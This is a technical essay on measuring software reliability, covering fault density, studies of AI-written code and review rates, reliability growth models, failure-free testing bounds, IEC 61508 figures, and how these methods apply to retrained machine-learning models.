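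Fault density is more useful when all of these choices stay fixed. Palix and colleagues ran the same checkers on every version of Linux 2.6 released between 2003 and 2011. The kernel more than doubled in size over that time, but faults per line fell. This is better evidence about a trend than the twelve figures in the review, though it covers only one system and a dozen kinds of fault. It also suggests that human-written code has no fixed fault rate.

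Even an exact fault density would not give a failure rate. Adams found that most faults rarely cause failures. *Defects Density*, by yegor256, quotes a 1999 warning from Fenton and Neil that attempts to equate the two measures had not stood up to empirical tests.

### Code written with AI

AI coding tools change both parts of the fraction. They produce more lines, and people may read each line less carefully.

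*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer, meaning proposed code changes that become part of the product. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 percent of them as written by AI.

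He and colleagues measured quality after merging mainly by the revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change. They did not count faults. The revert rate declined slightly across the company and did not rise when individual developers adopted AI.

Their figures for bug fixes are less reassuring. Using statistical models, they estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, total pull requests per developer grew 1.8-fold, reverts 1.4-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold. Relative to all pull requests, reverts fell by about a fifth and bug fixes rose by more than two-fifths. Lines changed per developer grew about 2.2-fold, so bug fixes per line changed rose by only about 16 percent. It is not obvious which denominator is fairer. He and colleagues note that the longer pull requests may partly reflect wordier code, and extra lines lower a program's fault density without removing any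 faults.

More bug fixes need not mean more bugs. The data did not include the company's issue tracker, so the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. In the week after an AI-labelled pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other code was merged, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. These developers therefore seem to have been busier in general. The test is rough because it links each fix to a repository, not to the lines that needed fixing.

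A revert rate misses many faults, because it counts a fault only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of patching it. Faults are often discovered late, judging by the kernel faults with a median life of a year and a half or more. He and colleagues looked for follow-up fixes within 7 and 14 days, and the company's use of AI rose most steeply in the last months of their data, so many faults from that period may not have been found yet.

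They also found that after the target was set, AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are changes that undo other changes. This figure is easy to misread because it does not measure how often developers reverted code that AI had written.

Meanwhile, people were searching less for faults, and in the formula above a fall in *s* can hide a rise in *D*. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent and may have caught some of the faults people no longer looked for. Human review can be even rarer in open-source projects, where *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of merged pull requests made by people working with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else.

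He and colleagues rightly conclude only that there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality, and they cannot rule out quality costs. The earlier studies they review had mixed results. One study of open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor found a persistent trade-off between speed and quality. In a controlled experiment, developers who later extended code written with AI help had no more difficulty maintaining it than those who worked on code written without AI.

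### Why a trained network has no fault density

Engineers can count faults in AI-written code in the usual way, but a trained network is different. Peng and Wallace define a fault as an incorrect step, process or data definition in a computer program. A network's steps are mostly multiplications and additions, which can all be correct even when the answer is wrong. A good network differs from a bad one of the same design in its parameters, and a large model has billions of them.

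Faulty parameters cannot be counted because individual parameters have no correct values. Swapping two units in a layer of the network, along with all their connections, changes the numbers at many positions in its list of parameters but leaves its output the same for every input. Comparing the network with a better one number by number would therefore turn up many differences that have no effect. The parameters that contribute to a wrong answer also contribute to right ones, so a wrong answer alone does not show that they are faulty.

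Peng and Wallace also treat a software failure as evidence that the software contains a fault. The inference is sound for the postage program, where an overcharged Irish parcel can be traced to particular lines of code. It fails for the model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, because even the best possible model makes some wrong predictions.

In machine learning, the nearest equivalent to faults per line of code may be the number of wrong labels per thousand training examples, which people can count and correct. But those faults are in the data, and a network can learn the right answer despite some of them. It can also give wrong answers when every label it was trained on is correct.

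The code that loads the data, runs the training and delivers the outputs does have a fault density. If a program swaps the red and blue values in every photograph before passing it to an image classifier, that is one fault, which a programmer can fix in a line or two. Until then, it may look like a weakness of the model, because the only symptom is a higher error rate. But a team could also halve the classifier's test error by retraining it on better photographs, and the fault density of the surrounding code would not change.

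## Failure records and the models that extrapolate them

Measuring how often a fault causes failures requires a record of both the failures and the amount of use that produced them. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, points out that most published data sets leave out the number of users and every other measure of use. One exception is Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM's software products. IBM had usage figures because it charged customers for machine usage. Jones calls the data set tiny, but few others like it are public.

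### Adams's study of IBM products

Adams wanted to know whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet caused them problems. The answer depends on how many problems each fault would later cause. He treated problems as events that occur randomly over running time, gave each fault its own rate, and estimated how those rates varied across faults.

The faults varied enormously in how often they caused failures. Hatton (2001), in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, summarises the results as showing that about 2 percent of the faults caused most of the observed failures, while a third caused failures so rarely that in practice they caused none. Suppose a program has 100 faults, of which two each cause a failure every thousand hours, 65 each cause one every million hours, and 33 never cause any. Repairing the two frequent faults would remove 97 percent of the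 failures, while repairing the other 98 would remove only 3 percent.

Adams found that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a relatively small number of faults that caused frequent failures, and that users discovered these faults early in a product's life. Once the code had accumulated hundreds of months of use, he thought the typical customer would do better to wait for a problem before installing the fix.

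Hatton, citing Adams, reports that one correction in seven was faulty. If a fix removes a fault with failure rate λ and has a one-in-seven chance of introducing a new fault with rate μ, it lowers the expected failure rate only if λ is greater than μ/7. A fault that took years to appear probably has a very small λ, but a new fault has not been through years of use and could have any rate. For example, if the old fault causes a failure every million hours and a new one would cause a failure every 10,000 hours, the fix adds, on average, about 14 times the failure rate it removes.

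### Do faults found in testing predict failures in use?

Adams's records came from products already in service. Managers would like to know before release which parts of a program will fail, and the obvious guide is where testers found faults. Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, tested whether those faults predict later failures in two releases of a commercial telephone-switching system, with 140 and 246 modules.

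In both releases, almost all the faults found before release were in modules that later showed almost no faults in operation. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, call this result devastating for much of their field. They conclude that a high fault density before release is more likely to indicate thorough testing than poor quality. They had no data on testing effort, so this explanation remained a conjecture.

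Modules with no faults after release contained 93 percent of the pre-release faults in the first release and 77 percent in the second. In the first release, a tenth of the modules contained all the post-release faults, so the other nine-tenths had none. Those nine-tenths would contain about 90 percent of the pre-release faults even if faults before and after release were unrelated. The 93 percent figure therefore suggests that there was no link, and is weak evidence for an inverse one.

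Later studies found a link in the expected direction. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) examined five releases of another telephone system. Modules without later faults contained 2 to 26 percent of the pre-release faults, compared with 13 to 36 percent in an earlier replication by other researchers. Modules with more faults before release also tended to have more afterwards, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.88. The "later" faults in the five releases were only those found in tests at the installation site, just before normal operation. Galinac Grbac and colleagues argue that including operational faults could only have lowered their percentages, since more modules would then have had later faults.

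They also discuss a study by Wu and others in which two successive projects, with the same developers and tools, gave inconsistent results. Wu's team attributed the difference to the effort spent on review and testing. Finding many faults before release can therefore indicate either a bad module or thorough testing, and a manager who has not recorded the testing effort cannot tell which.

### A reliability growth model, step by step

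A reliability growth model uses the times of a program's past failures to predict future ones as programmers remove faults. Jelinski and Moranda's model, one of the simplest, assumes that a program starts with *N* faults, each of which independently causes failures at the same rate, φ per hour. It also assumes that programmers remove each fault perfectly as soon as it causes a failure, and that people use the program in the same way throughout.

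The failure rate then starts at *N*φ and drops by φ with each repair, so after *i* repairs the expected wait for the next failure is 1/((*N* − *i*)φ) hours. With 10 faults and a φ of 0.01, the expected wait is 10 hours for the first failure and 100 hours for the last.

In practice the engineer knows the waits *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ between the *n* failures so far, but not *N* or φ. The usual method is to choose the values that make those waits most probable, which means solving two equations:

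φ = *n* / Σ (*N* − *i* + 1)·*t*ᵢ  and  Σ 1/(*N* − *i* + 1) = φ · Σ *t*ᵢ,

where each sum runs from *i* = 1 to *n*. Suppose the first five waits are 10, 11.1, 12.5, 14.3 and 16.7 hours. The equations then give *N* = 10 and φ = 0.01, so five faults remain. The table shows how the answer changes if only the fifth wait is different.

| Fifth wait (hours) | Estimated faults left | Estimated failure rate now (per hour) | Expected wait for the next failure (hours) |
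|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7 | 5 | 0.050 | 20 |
| 12 | 14 | 0.069 | 14.5 |
| 8 | No finite estimate | 0.089 | 11 |

Waits vary a good deal by chance, so an engineer could easily have seen any of these values. Across them, the prediction for the next failure changes by less than a factor of two, but the estimated number of remaining faults goes from five to infinity. Bishop and Bloomfield likewise say in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* that growth models in general tend to work over the short term but lack predictive power over much longer periods of use.

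Adams's results contradict the assumption in Jelinski and Moranda's model that all faults cause failures at the same rate. If a few faults cause failures often and many do so rarely, the first repairs lower the failure rate steeply while many rare faults remain. The model underestimates how many remain, so its long-range predictions will tend to be too optimistic.

Nagel and Skrivan (1982), in *Software reliability*, made repeated runs with independently generated inputs in a controlled experiment to estimate how often each fault caused failures. An ordinary project debugs its program only once, which gives too little data to estimate these rates well. The rates differed so widely that, in their view, many of the popular models were invalid. They also found that the logarithm of a program's failure rate fell almost linearly as they corrected faults. A later NASA study of radar-tracking software,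 *An experiment in software reliability*, found approximately the same pattern. According to Shape of Code's *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* (2018), researchers replicated the work three times, which is very rare in software engineering.

Other models drop the assumption of equal rates, but none has proved best. Miller (1991) argues in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* that there is in general no correct formula for reliability growth, and that one that fits past failures well may still predict future ones badly. Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* argues that there is too little data to be confident that any proposed model predicts consistently better than the others.

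### Extrapolating to one chance in a billion

Butler and Finelli used Nagel and Skrivan's data to ask whether a growth model could ever support the reliability claims made for flight-control software. For the program called A1, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first fault was gone and 0.00077 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to its natural logarithm:

ln *p* = 0.2358 − 1.415*n*,

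where *n* is the number of faults removed. On this line each removal divides the failure probability by about four. The target was the failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input worked out earlier for a ten-hour flight. The line drops below the target once programmers have removed 23 faults.

But they can remove the 23rd fault only after it has caused a failure. By then, the predicted failure probability is 9.38 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one failure in 107 trillion inputs. At 10 inputs a second, finding that fault would take about 340,000 years.

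The number 23 depends heavily on the fitted line, which describes the later data poorly. The last three removals lowered A1's failure probability by a factor of only 3.4, while the line predicts a twelvefold drop from the seventh removal alone. If the probability kept falling at the slower pace of those three, A1 would need about 65 further removals. The final wait would still be between roughly 760,000 and 1.1 million years, because however many repairs come first, testers have to wait for a failure whose probability is only a little above the target.

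The same is true of the other five programs in the experiment. Program B2 improved fastest and would need 9 removals, with the last fault taking 45,000 years to find. Program A3 improved slowest and would need 58 removals and 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli estimate that testing a finished program without a growth model would take about 1.14 million years, so the model shortens the time for A1 by a factor of a little over three.

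They also considered a much slower system that receives one input a minute and that testers can run a thousand times faster than real time. For the six programs to reach one failure in a billion hours, testers would need between 19 and 66 years to find the last fault. All these figures assume that the straight line continues far beyond the data. The calculation is therefore a strong argument against using growth models for extreme targets, but not against using them for modest ones, where testers see enough failures to check the model's predictions as they go.

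### A worst-case bound

Bishop and Bloomfield ask how unreliable a program could still be after *t* hours of use, given the number of faults it started with, rather than fitting a curve to its past failures.

A fault with failure rate λ has a probability of e^(−λ*t*) of causing no failure in *t* hours, and so of escaping repair. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is

λ · e^(−λ*t*).

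This is small if λ is large, because the fault has almost certainly shown itself and gone. It is also small if λ is small, because the fault hardly ever causes a failure. The worst case lies between the two, at λ = 1/*t*, where the contribution is 1/(e*t*), with e ≈ 2.718. With *N* faults at the start, the expected failure rate after *t* hours can therefore be no higher than

*N* / (e*t*).

The million-line program in Humphrey's estimate starts with 6,000 faults. If all copies of such a program accumulate a million hours of use between them, the bound is 0.0022 failures an hour, or one every 450 hours. Ten times as much use makes the bound ten times lower. Extreme reliability can't be proved quickly this way either, since even a program with a single fault would need 368 million hours of use before the bound reached one failure in a billion hours.

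The derivation rests on three assumptions: removing a fault leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged, the operational profile stays stable, and programmers correct every fault as soon as it causes a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield examine what happens when these assumptions don't hold. If a fault has to cause *d* failures before anyone can identify it, the bound becomes *d* times higher. If use moves into a new area, failures may increase sharply for a while, but the bound should hold again once use has covered all the areas. If a faulty repair replaces one fault with another, the new fault's contribution is at most 1/(e(*t* − *t*_c)), where *t*_c is the time of the repair. Time is counted from the repair for that fault alone, which makes little difference after enough further use.

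This robustness makes the bound somewhat pessimistic. If the faults' rates are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over five powers of ten, the bound is about four times too high. Bishop and Bloomfield compared it with test data from three programs that together had 31 distinct faults, and most of the times to failure were longer than the bound required. But they already knew the number of faults. A developer has to estimate *N* in advance, probably from a fault density, and an estimate ten times too low makes the bound ten times too low.

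### When the repair is a new model

Developers usually correct a learned model by retraining it or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Either can spoil answers that had nothing to do with the correction, as happened with the speech model retrained on medical recordings. Repairs to conventional software can do this too, as Adams's faulty fixes show, but a programmer can see which lines have changed and often show that the rest of the program does not depend on them, which nobody can do for a change to millions of parameters.

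Yang and colleagues measured a doubled risk for underspecified prompts, which is some evidence of this problem. But their measurement covers changes to the prompt as well as to the model, so it does not show how much is lost when only the model changes.

An average test error cannot show such losses. Suppose an old model fails on 1,000 of 10,000 requests and its successor fails on 800. The test error has fallen from 10 to 8 percent, but very different changes in which requests fail could produce the same drop.

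| How the two models' failures overlap | Old failures repaired | New failures on requests the old model handled |
|---|---|---|
| The new model fails only where the old one did | 200 | 0 |
| The failures are statistically independent | 920 | 720 |
| The models never fail on the same request | 1,000 | 800 |

To find out which case applies, the developer has to compare the models request by request. Some differences between language models will be random. A prompt that fails on one attempt in five has a 16 percent chance of succeeding on one run and failing on the next, with no change to the model. Running the old model twice on the same requests shows how many apparent regressions (cases that used to work and now fail) to expect from chance.

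Regressions violate a basic assumption of growth models. Miller showed that if people use a program in a constant way and every fix is perfect, the failure rate can only fall, and it falls more and more slowly. Retraining offers no such guarantee, and there is no stock of *N* faults for the developer to remove. Test error may still fall steadily across a series of models. That is evidence that the developers have been improving their models, and it may be a reasonable basis for guessing how the next one will do, but the guess depends on their future work. Jelinski and Moranda's model at least describes a mechanism by which past repairs make later failures rarer.

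Records from earlier versions lose much of their value for the same reason. In Bishop and Bloomfield's analysis, a faulty repair resets the operating time for one fault, but retraining resets it for all of them, because any failure afterwards might be new. If a company retrains its model every month, then after two years only the latest month counts, and even a bound of the form *N*/(e*t*) would be 24 times weaker than one based on the whole record. Makers of automated vehicles face a similar question when they add up miles driven with different software. An unchanged model is simpler to assess, because dividing its failures by its uses gives a direct estimate of its failure probability without modelling reliability growth, as long as the record is reasonably complete.

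After updating a model, a developer can rerun logged requests and keep the old verdict wherever the new answer is identical to the old one. If a classifier's answers change on 500 of 10,000 logged images, people have to judge only those 500. The method works less well for conversations, because a user's second message depends on the model's first reply, and the new model may reply differently.

Programmers can also repair some errors outside the model. If a speech model keeps misspelling a drug's name, a programmer can add a rule that corrects the spelling in the finished transcript. The rule is ordinary code and doesn't change the model's other answers, so this kind of repair comes much closer to removing a single fault. However, a simple rule can't recognise most errors that speech and language models make.

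Adams's advice about fixes also applies to customers who are offered a new model. A customer whose requests fail once in a thousand has little to gain from a new model that lowers the average test error from 10 to 8 percent. If the new model fails on one in 500 of the requests that the old one handled correctly, this customer's requests will fail more often, even if the new model fixes every old failure.

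## What tests without a failure can show

Dividing failures by uses gives an estimated failure probability of zero for any program that has not failed yet. A program that has passed ten tests gets the same estimate as one that has passed ten million, although ten million passes are much stronger evidence of reliability. Statisticians therefore calculate an upper bound, the highest failure probability that is still credible given the number of passes.

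### The bound

Suppose a program fails each test with probability *p*, independently of the other tests. It then passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a hundred, the program passes 300 tests in a row only 4.9 percent of the time. A tester who sees 300 passes can conclude that either *p* is below one in a hundred or something fairly unlikely has happened.

For the general formula, set the chance of a clean run to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

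(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* tests without a failure, the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below 3/*n*. At 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the number of failure-free tests needed for two common targets at 99 percent confidence, which is about 4,600 for one failure in a thousand and 46,000 for one in ten thousand. The same formula works for continuous operation, with hours in place of tests.

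The 95 percent describes the method. A program with a failure probability above 3/*n* will pass *n* tests less than one time in twenty. A clean run alone doesn't show that this particular program has a 95 percent chance of being good enough, although Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) interpret the figure that way in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. If a company submits 1,000 programs that all fail slightly more than once in a hundred inputs, nearly 50 of them will pass 300 tests, even though none meets the one-in-a-hundred limit.

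The tests also have to be independent draws from the operational profile. Repeating a test on a conventional program adds no evidence, because the result will be the same. A tester who replays 100 recorded flights 50 times each has run 5,000 tests, but the bound is 3/100, not 3/5,000.

### After one failure

If one test fails, the tests can still support a reliability claim, but a weaker one. The chance of at most one failure in *n* tests is very nearly e^(−*np*) · (1 + *np*), and setting this to 0.05 gives *p* = 4.7/*n*. The same method works for two failures.

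| Failures in *n* tests | Bound at 95% | Bound at 99% | Tests needed to show less than one in 1,000 at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 4.6/*n* | 4,600 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 6.6/*n* | 6,600 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 8.4/*n* | 8,400 |

If nobody changes the program, a tester who planned 6,600 tests can accept one failure and still make the claim, so Daniels and Tudor are too strict when they write that testers who observe a failure have to start the experiment again. The tester does have to choose the plan in advance. Someone who plans 4,600 tests and extends the run to 6,600 only after seeing a failure gets two chances to pass a bad program, which raises the risk of passing one from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

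In safety-critical work, however, engineers nearly always repair the fault, so the program is no longer the one that passed the earlier tests. Littlewood's conservative rule is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last repair. A growth model would also use the earlier record, but it can't rule out that the last repair made the program less reliable. Because of the repair, Daniels and Tudor's advice is usually right in practice.

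### Starting from a belief

Bayesian statisticians describe what an observer believes about the failure rate as a probability distribution and update it with the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply this to a program that has run for *t*₀ hours. They start with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, *a* and *b*, and an average of *a*/*b*. After *x* failures, the observer's belief is again a gamma distribution, with *a* + *x* in place of *a* and *b* + *t*₀ in place of *b*. The probability of running another *t* hours without failure is then

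((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^(*a* + *x*).

For an observer who begins with a particular kind of complete ignorance and sees no failures in time *t*₀, the formula for the chance of no failures in a further time *t* reduces to *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). This is one half when *t* equals *t*₀, so a program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must already have seen a billion.

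This version of ignorance corresponds to *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which treats all failure rates as equally likely before testing. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, it gives a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is below 3/*t*₀, so an observer who starts from it can correctly read "95 percent confidence" as a 95 percent probability. One failure during the *t*₀ hours would raise the exponent from 1 to 2 and lower the chance of no failures in the next *t*₀ hours from a half to a quarter.

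No single formula represents prior ignorance, though. Setting *a* to 0.5, another common choice, raises the even chance to 71 percent. Setting it to 0 gives 100 percent after any clean run, however short, which is absurd. Littlewood and Strigini admit this difficulty but point out that changing the formula cannot close a gap of several powers of ten between what safety requires and what tests can show.

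An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can claim more, but Littlewood and Strigini show that the test then contributes little. To give the program an even chance of running a million hours without failure after testing it for only a thousand, the observer essentially has to believe that before the test. With *a* = 1, the test raises the number of failure-free hours given an even chance from 999,000 to 1,000,000.

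### The figures in IEC 61508

The general safety standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. Annex D of Part 7 lists how much failure-free use a developer must have recorded before existing software can qualify for each level. The table follows the copy in Daniels and Tudor, with one figure corrected.

| Level | Failure probability per demand | Clean demands, 99% / 95% | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours, 99% / 95% |
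|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 460,000 / 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4.6 billion / 3 billion |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 46,000 / 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 460 million / 300 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 4,600 / 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 46 million / 30 million |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 460 / 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 million / 3 million |

For level 1 in continuous operation, Daniels and Tudor's copy lists 3 million hours at 95 percent confidence but only 460,000 at 99 percent. This must be a misprint, because higher confidence cannot require less evidence. Dividing 4.6 by a failure rate of one in a million per hour gives 4.6 million hours, which is also Ladkin and Littlewood's figure for that rate.

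The table is also stricter than the levels themselves. A function qualifies for level 3 if it fails less than once in a thousand demands, and showing this at 99 percent confidence takes 4,600 demands without a failure. The table lists 46,000, which would show that the function fails less than once in ten thousand demands, the lower limit of the level 3 band. Ladkin and Littlewood base their tables on the upper limits, so their figures for each level are one-tenth as large.

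Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, object that the annex uses two-sided intervals, although nobody needs to know how confident they can be that a failure probability is *above* some value. But the annex's constants, 3 and 4.6, come from one-sided bounds; two-sided intervals would give about 3.7 and 5.3. They may have meant the bands, which do have lower limits.

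Engineers have met testing requirements of this size for modest reliability targets. The primary protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has about 100,000 lines of code and was originally meant to fail at most once in ten thousand demands. According to Littlewood, the tests available at licensing were not statistically representative of real demands. Experts agreed that the evidence as a whole supported a claim of only one failure in a thousand demands, which was enough because the plant also has a simple hard-wired backup. Engineers later ran a statistical test of the size needed to test the original figure.

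### One failure in a billion

Butler and Finelli's figure of 1.14 million years for testing a finished program is for a life test, in which engineers run copies of a system under real operating conditions and wait for failures. At a constant failure rate, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Running more copies at once shortens the wait proportionally.

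| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even 114 years is optimistic, because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. To support the claim at 95 percent confidence, 10,000 copies would have to run without a failure for three times as long, about 340 years. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

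The target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. This implies about 100 million flying hours. Even if the fleet flew all of them without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence would be 3 in 100 million per hour, or 30 times the target.

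Slow systems that testers can run fast are an exception. If a system receives few inputs during its ten-hour mission, each input can have a higher failure probability, and testers need fewer inputs to check that probability. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected test time for one copy of the system when each test takes a tenth of a second.

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
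| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They doubt that this helps much. A flight-control system needs about ten inputs a second, and testers can't lower that rate to make testing easier. Slower systems usually do more computing for each input, so many of them need more than a tenth of a second. Someone also has to check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

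### When the oracle becomes the bottleneck

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, measured how much checking the results slows testing, using a control algorithm already in service. The oracle, which decided whether each test passed, was a formal specification that a computer could execute. With the oracle, the test environment handled 320 cases a second on each processor core, while the algorithm alone could run about a million. Showing with 99 percent confidence that the failure probability is no more than one in a million takes 4.61 million tests without a failure, or four hours on one core at 320 a second. Running the algorithm on that many cases without checking the results would take about five seconds.

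Some programs have so few possible inputs that sampling is unnecessary. Ashmore considers one that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, which makes about 134 million combinations. He estimates that a 32-core machine could test all of them within a day.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that cheap computing lets testers simulate far more operation than they could twenty years earlier, which makes other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted. They also deny ever having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in ten thousand demands, on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required.

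The damage from a bad oracle depends on the kind of mistake it makes. If it misses half of all failures at random, the bound doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*, and twice as many tests restore it. But if whoever wrote the oracle misread a requirement the same way the programmer did, the oracle will accept the same wrong answer every time. If there is a 5 percent chance of this, increasing the number of tests from 4 million to 4 billion doesn't reduce it, and the tester would do better to have someone else check the oracle.

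### Daniels and Tudor's objections

The bound holds only if a program has the same chance of failure on every test. Daniels and Tudor argue that most programs don't meet this condition, mainly because they store information from one run to the next. They imagine a program that adds 1 to a 16-bit counter each time it runs and gives a wrong output when the counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. After the program passes 65,535 tests in a row, a tester would conclude with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 21,800 runs, but it fails on the next test.

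The environment can change too. Suppose a program that cannot handle 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and the next day it fails. Daniels and Tudor say that before the failure "we would have had a high degree of confidence" in it. The record justifies less confidence than they suggest, since 35,040 hours without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one in 16 months. Still, the ignorance formula would give a 0.07 percent chance of a failure in the next 24 hours, when a failure is certain.

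They raise several other objections. Running a million copies for an hour each shows little about what happens in the second hour. Programs can contain hidden modes, such as the flight simulator inside Excel 97. Defects cluster in a few components, so finding one should make engineers suspect others nearby. Any change to the software or its use invalidates the record unless someone can justify carrying it over. They concede that the model may suit a simple safety interlock that stores nothing.

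### The replies

Ladkin and Littlewood had made the case for the statistical view seven years earlier. Their conditions are strict: future inputs must have the same distribution as those in the record, the program must effectively store nothing between uses, its chance of failure must stay constant, and the testers must detect every failure. They warn that developers who simply plug their operating hours into Annex D will generally get a meaningless answer.

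The ban on stored information still lets a program remember things while it processes a single input. A controller that reacts when the temperature rises too fast has to remember earlier readings, so Ladkin and Littlewood treat the whole sequence of readings as one input, after which the program starts afresh. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, applies similar reasoning to the example of the counter. Before calculating anything, an engineer has to define a trial, which must start from a known state and not depend on earlier trials. If operators reset the program before each use, the counter never reaches 65,535. Otherwise, everything from one restart to the next is a single trial, and 65,535 runs without a restart are one unfinished trial. For the same reason, the record of the million copies supports claims only about the first hour after starting.

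In the leap-year case, Ladkin points out that the date is an input to the program and that the record contains no 29 February. Littlewood and Strigini call this a textbook sampling mistake. A tester who set the clock to random dates from the whole four-year cycle would have a 95 percent chance of testing 29 February at least once in about 4,400 tests.

That answer is correct, but the tester has to know that the date matters. Daniels and Tudor's underlying point is that it is very hard to list everything in the environment that a program depends on. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves give a good example. The developer of one moderately critical system had assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

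Clustered defects are less of a problem when a test run has no failures. The bound depends only on the total chance of failure, whether it comes from ten faults in one component or one fault in each of ten components. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that dependence between faults does not matter if one is interested only in the time to the first failure. Clustering becomes important after a failure, when engineers have to decide where to look for more faults.

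Ladkin and Littlewood agree with Daniels and Tudor more than the tone of their exchange suggests. They discuss a client that had logged about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, and they reject the reliability claim based on those logs as firmly as Daniels and Tudor would, because each run from start-up to shutdown is a single, very long input, and no two runs are likely to be the same.

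They insist that the two distributions be "identical", but the mathematics requires less. Future inputs don't have to be ones that testers have already tried, just as an opinion poll doesn't have to reach every voter. Small differences between the distributions also have a limited effect. Suppose one input in 10,000 in the new use is of a kind that never occurred in the tests, and the rest are distributed as before. At worst, the program fails on all the new ones, which adds 0.0001 to its failure probability. This barely affects a claim of one failure in a hundred, but it makes a claim of one in a million worthless.

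Littlewood and Strigini also defend the model for nuclear protection systems, where demands may be a year apart and one outcome is unlikely to affect the next. As an alternative to statistics, Daniels and Tudor cite the record of DO-178B, the earlier version of the airborne-software standard. They say that in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service was destroyed because software developed to that standard failed to meet its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is also a statistical argument, but a vague one. Their 1993 article gives a way to make it precise. If a method has succeeded on all *n* products so far and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successes, the chance that it fails on the next product is still 1 in 22.

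In *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) respond to the view that software cannot be random because it is deterministic, and they distinguish determinism from predictability.

### How the objections apply to learned systems

The objection about stored state is much weaker for a simple learned model. An image classifier with fixed parameters carries nothing over from one image to the next, so in this respect it resembles the interlock that Daniels and Tudor accept. A chatbot's answer depends on earlier messages, but if it keeps no memory between conversations, a tester can count each conversation as one trial. An AI agent that saves notes and files between tasks is harder to test. Resetting it before each task makes the trials independent, but users who never reset it will be using a different system from the one tested.

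Test length is also less of an obstacle for learned models, because their developers rarely claim failure probabilities near one in a billion. Showing that a model fails less than once in a hundred inputs takes only 300 tests without a failure. Many models would fail well before the 300th test, and the tester can then estimate the failure probability from the failures. The objection that software is deterministic also doesn't apply to a language model that draws its words at random.

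The objection about changing environments is much stronger for trained networks. An engineer can search a conventional program for the places where it reads the date, although such searches miss things, as the jammer showed. Nobody can search a trained network in that way for the image features it relies on, such as the differences between adults and children that misled the Covid models.

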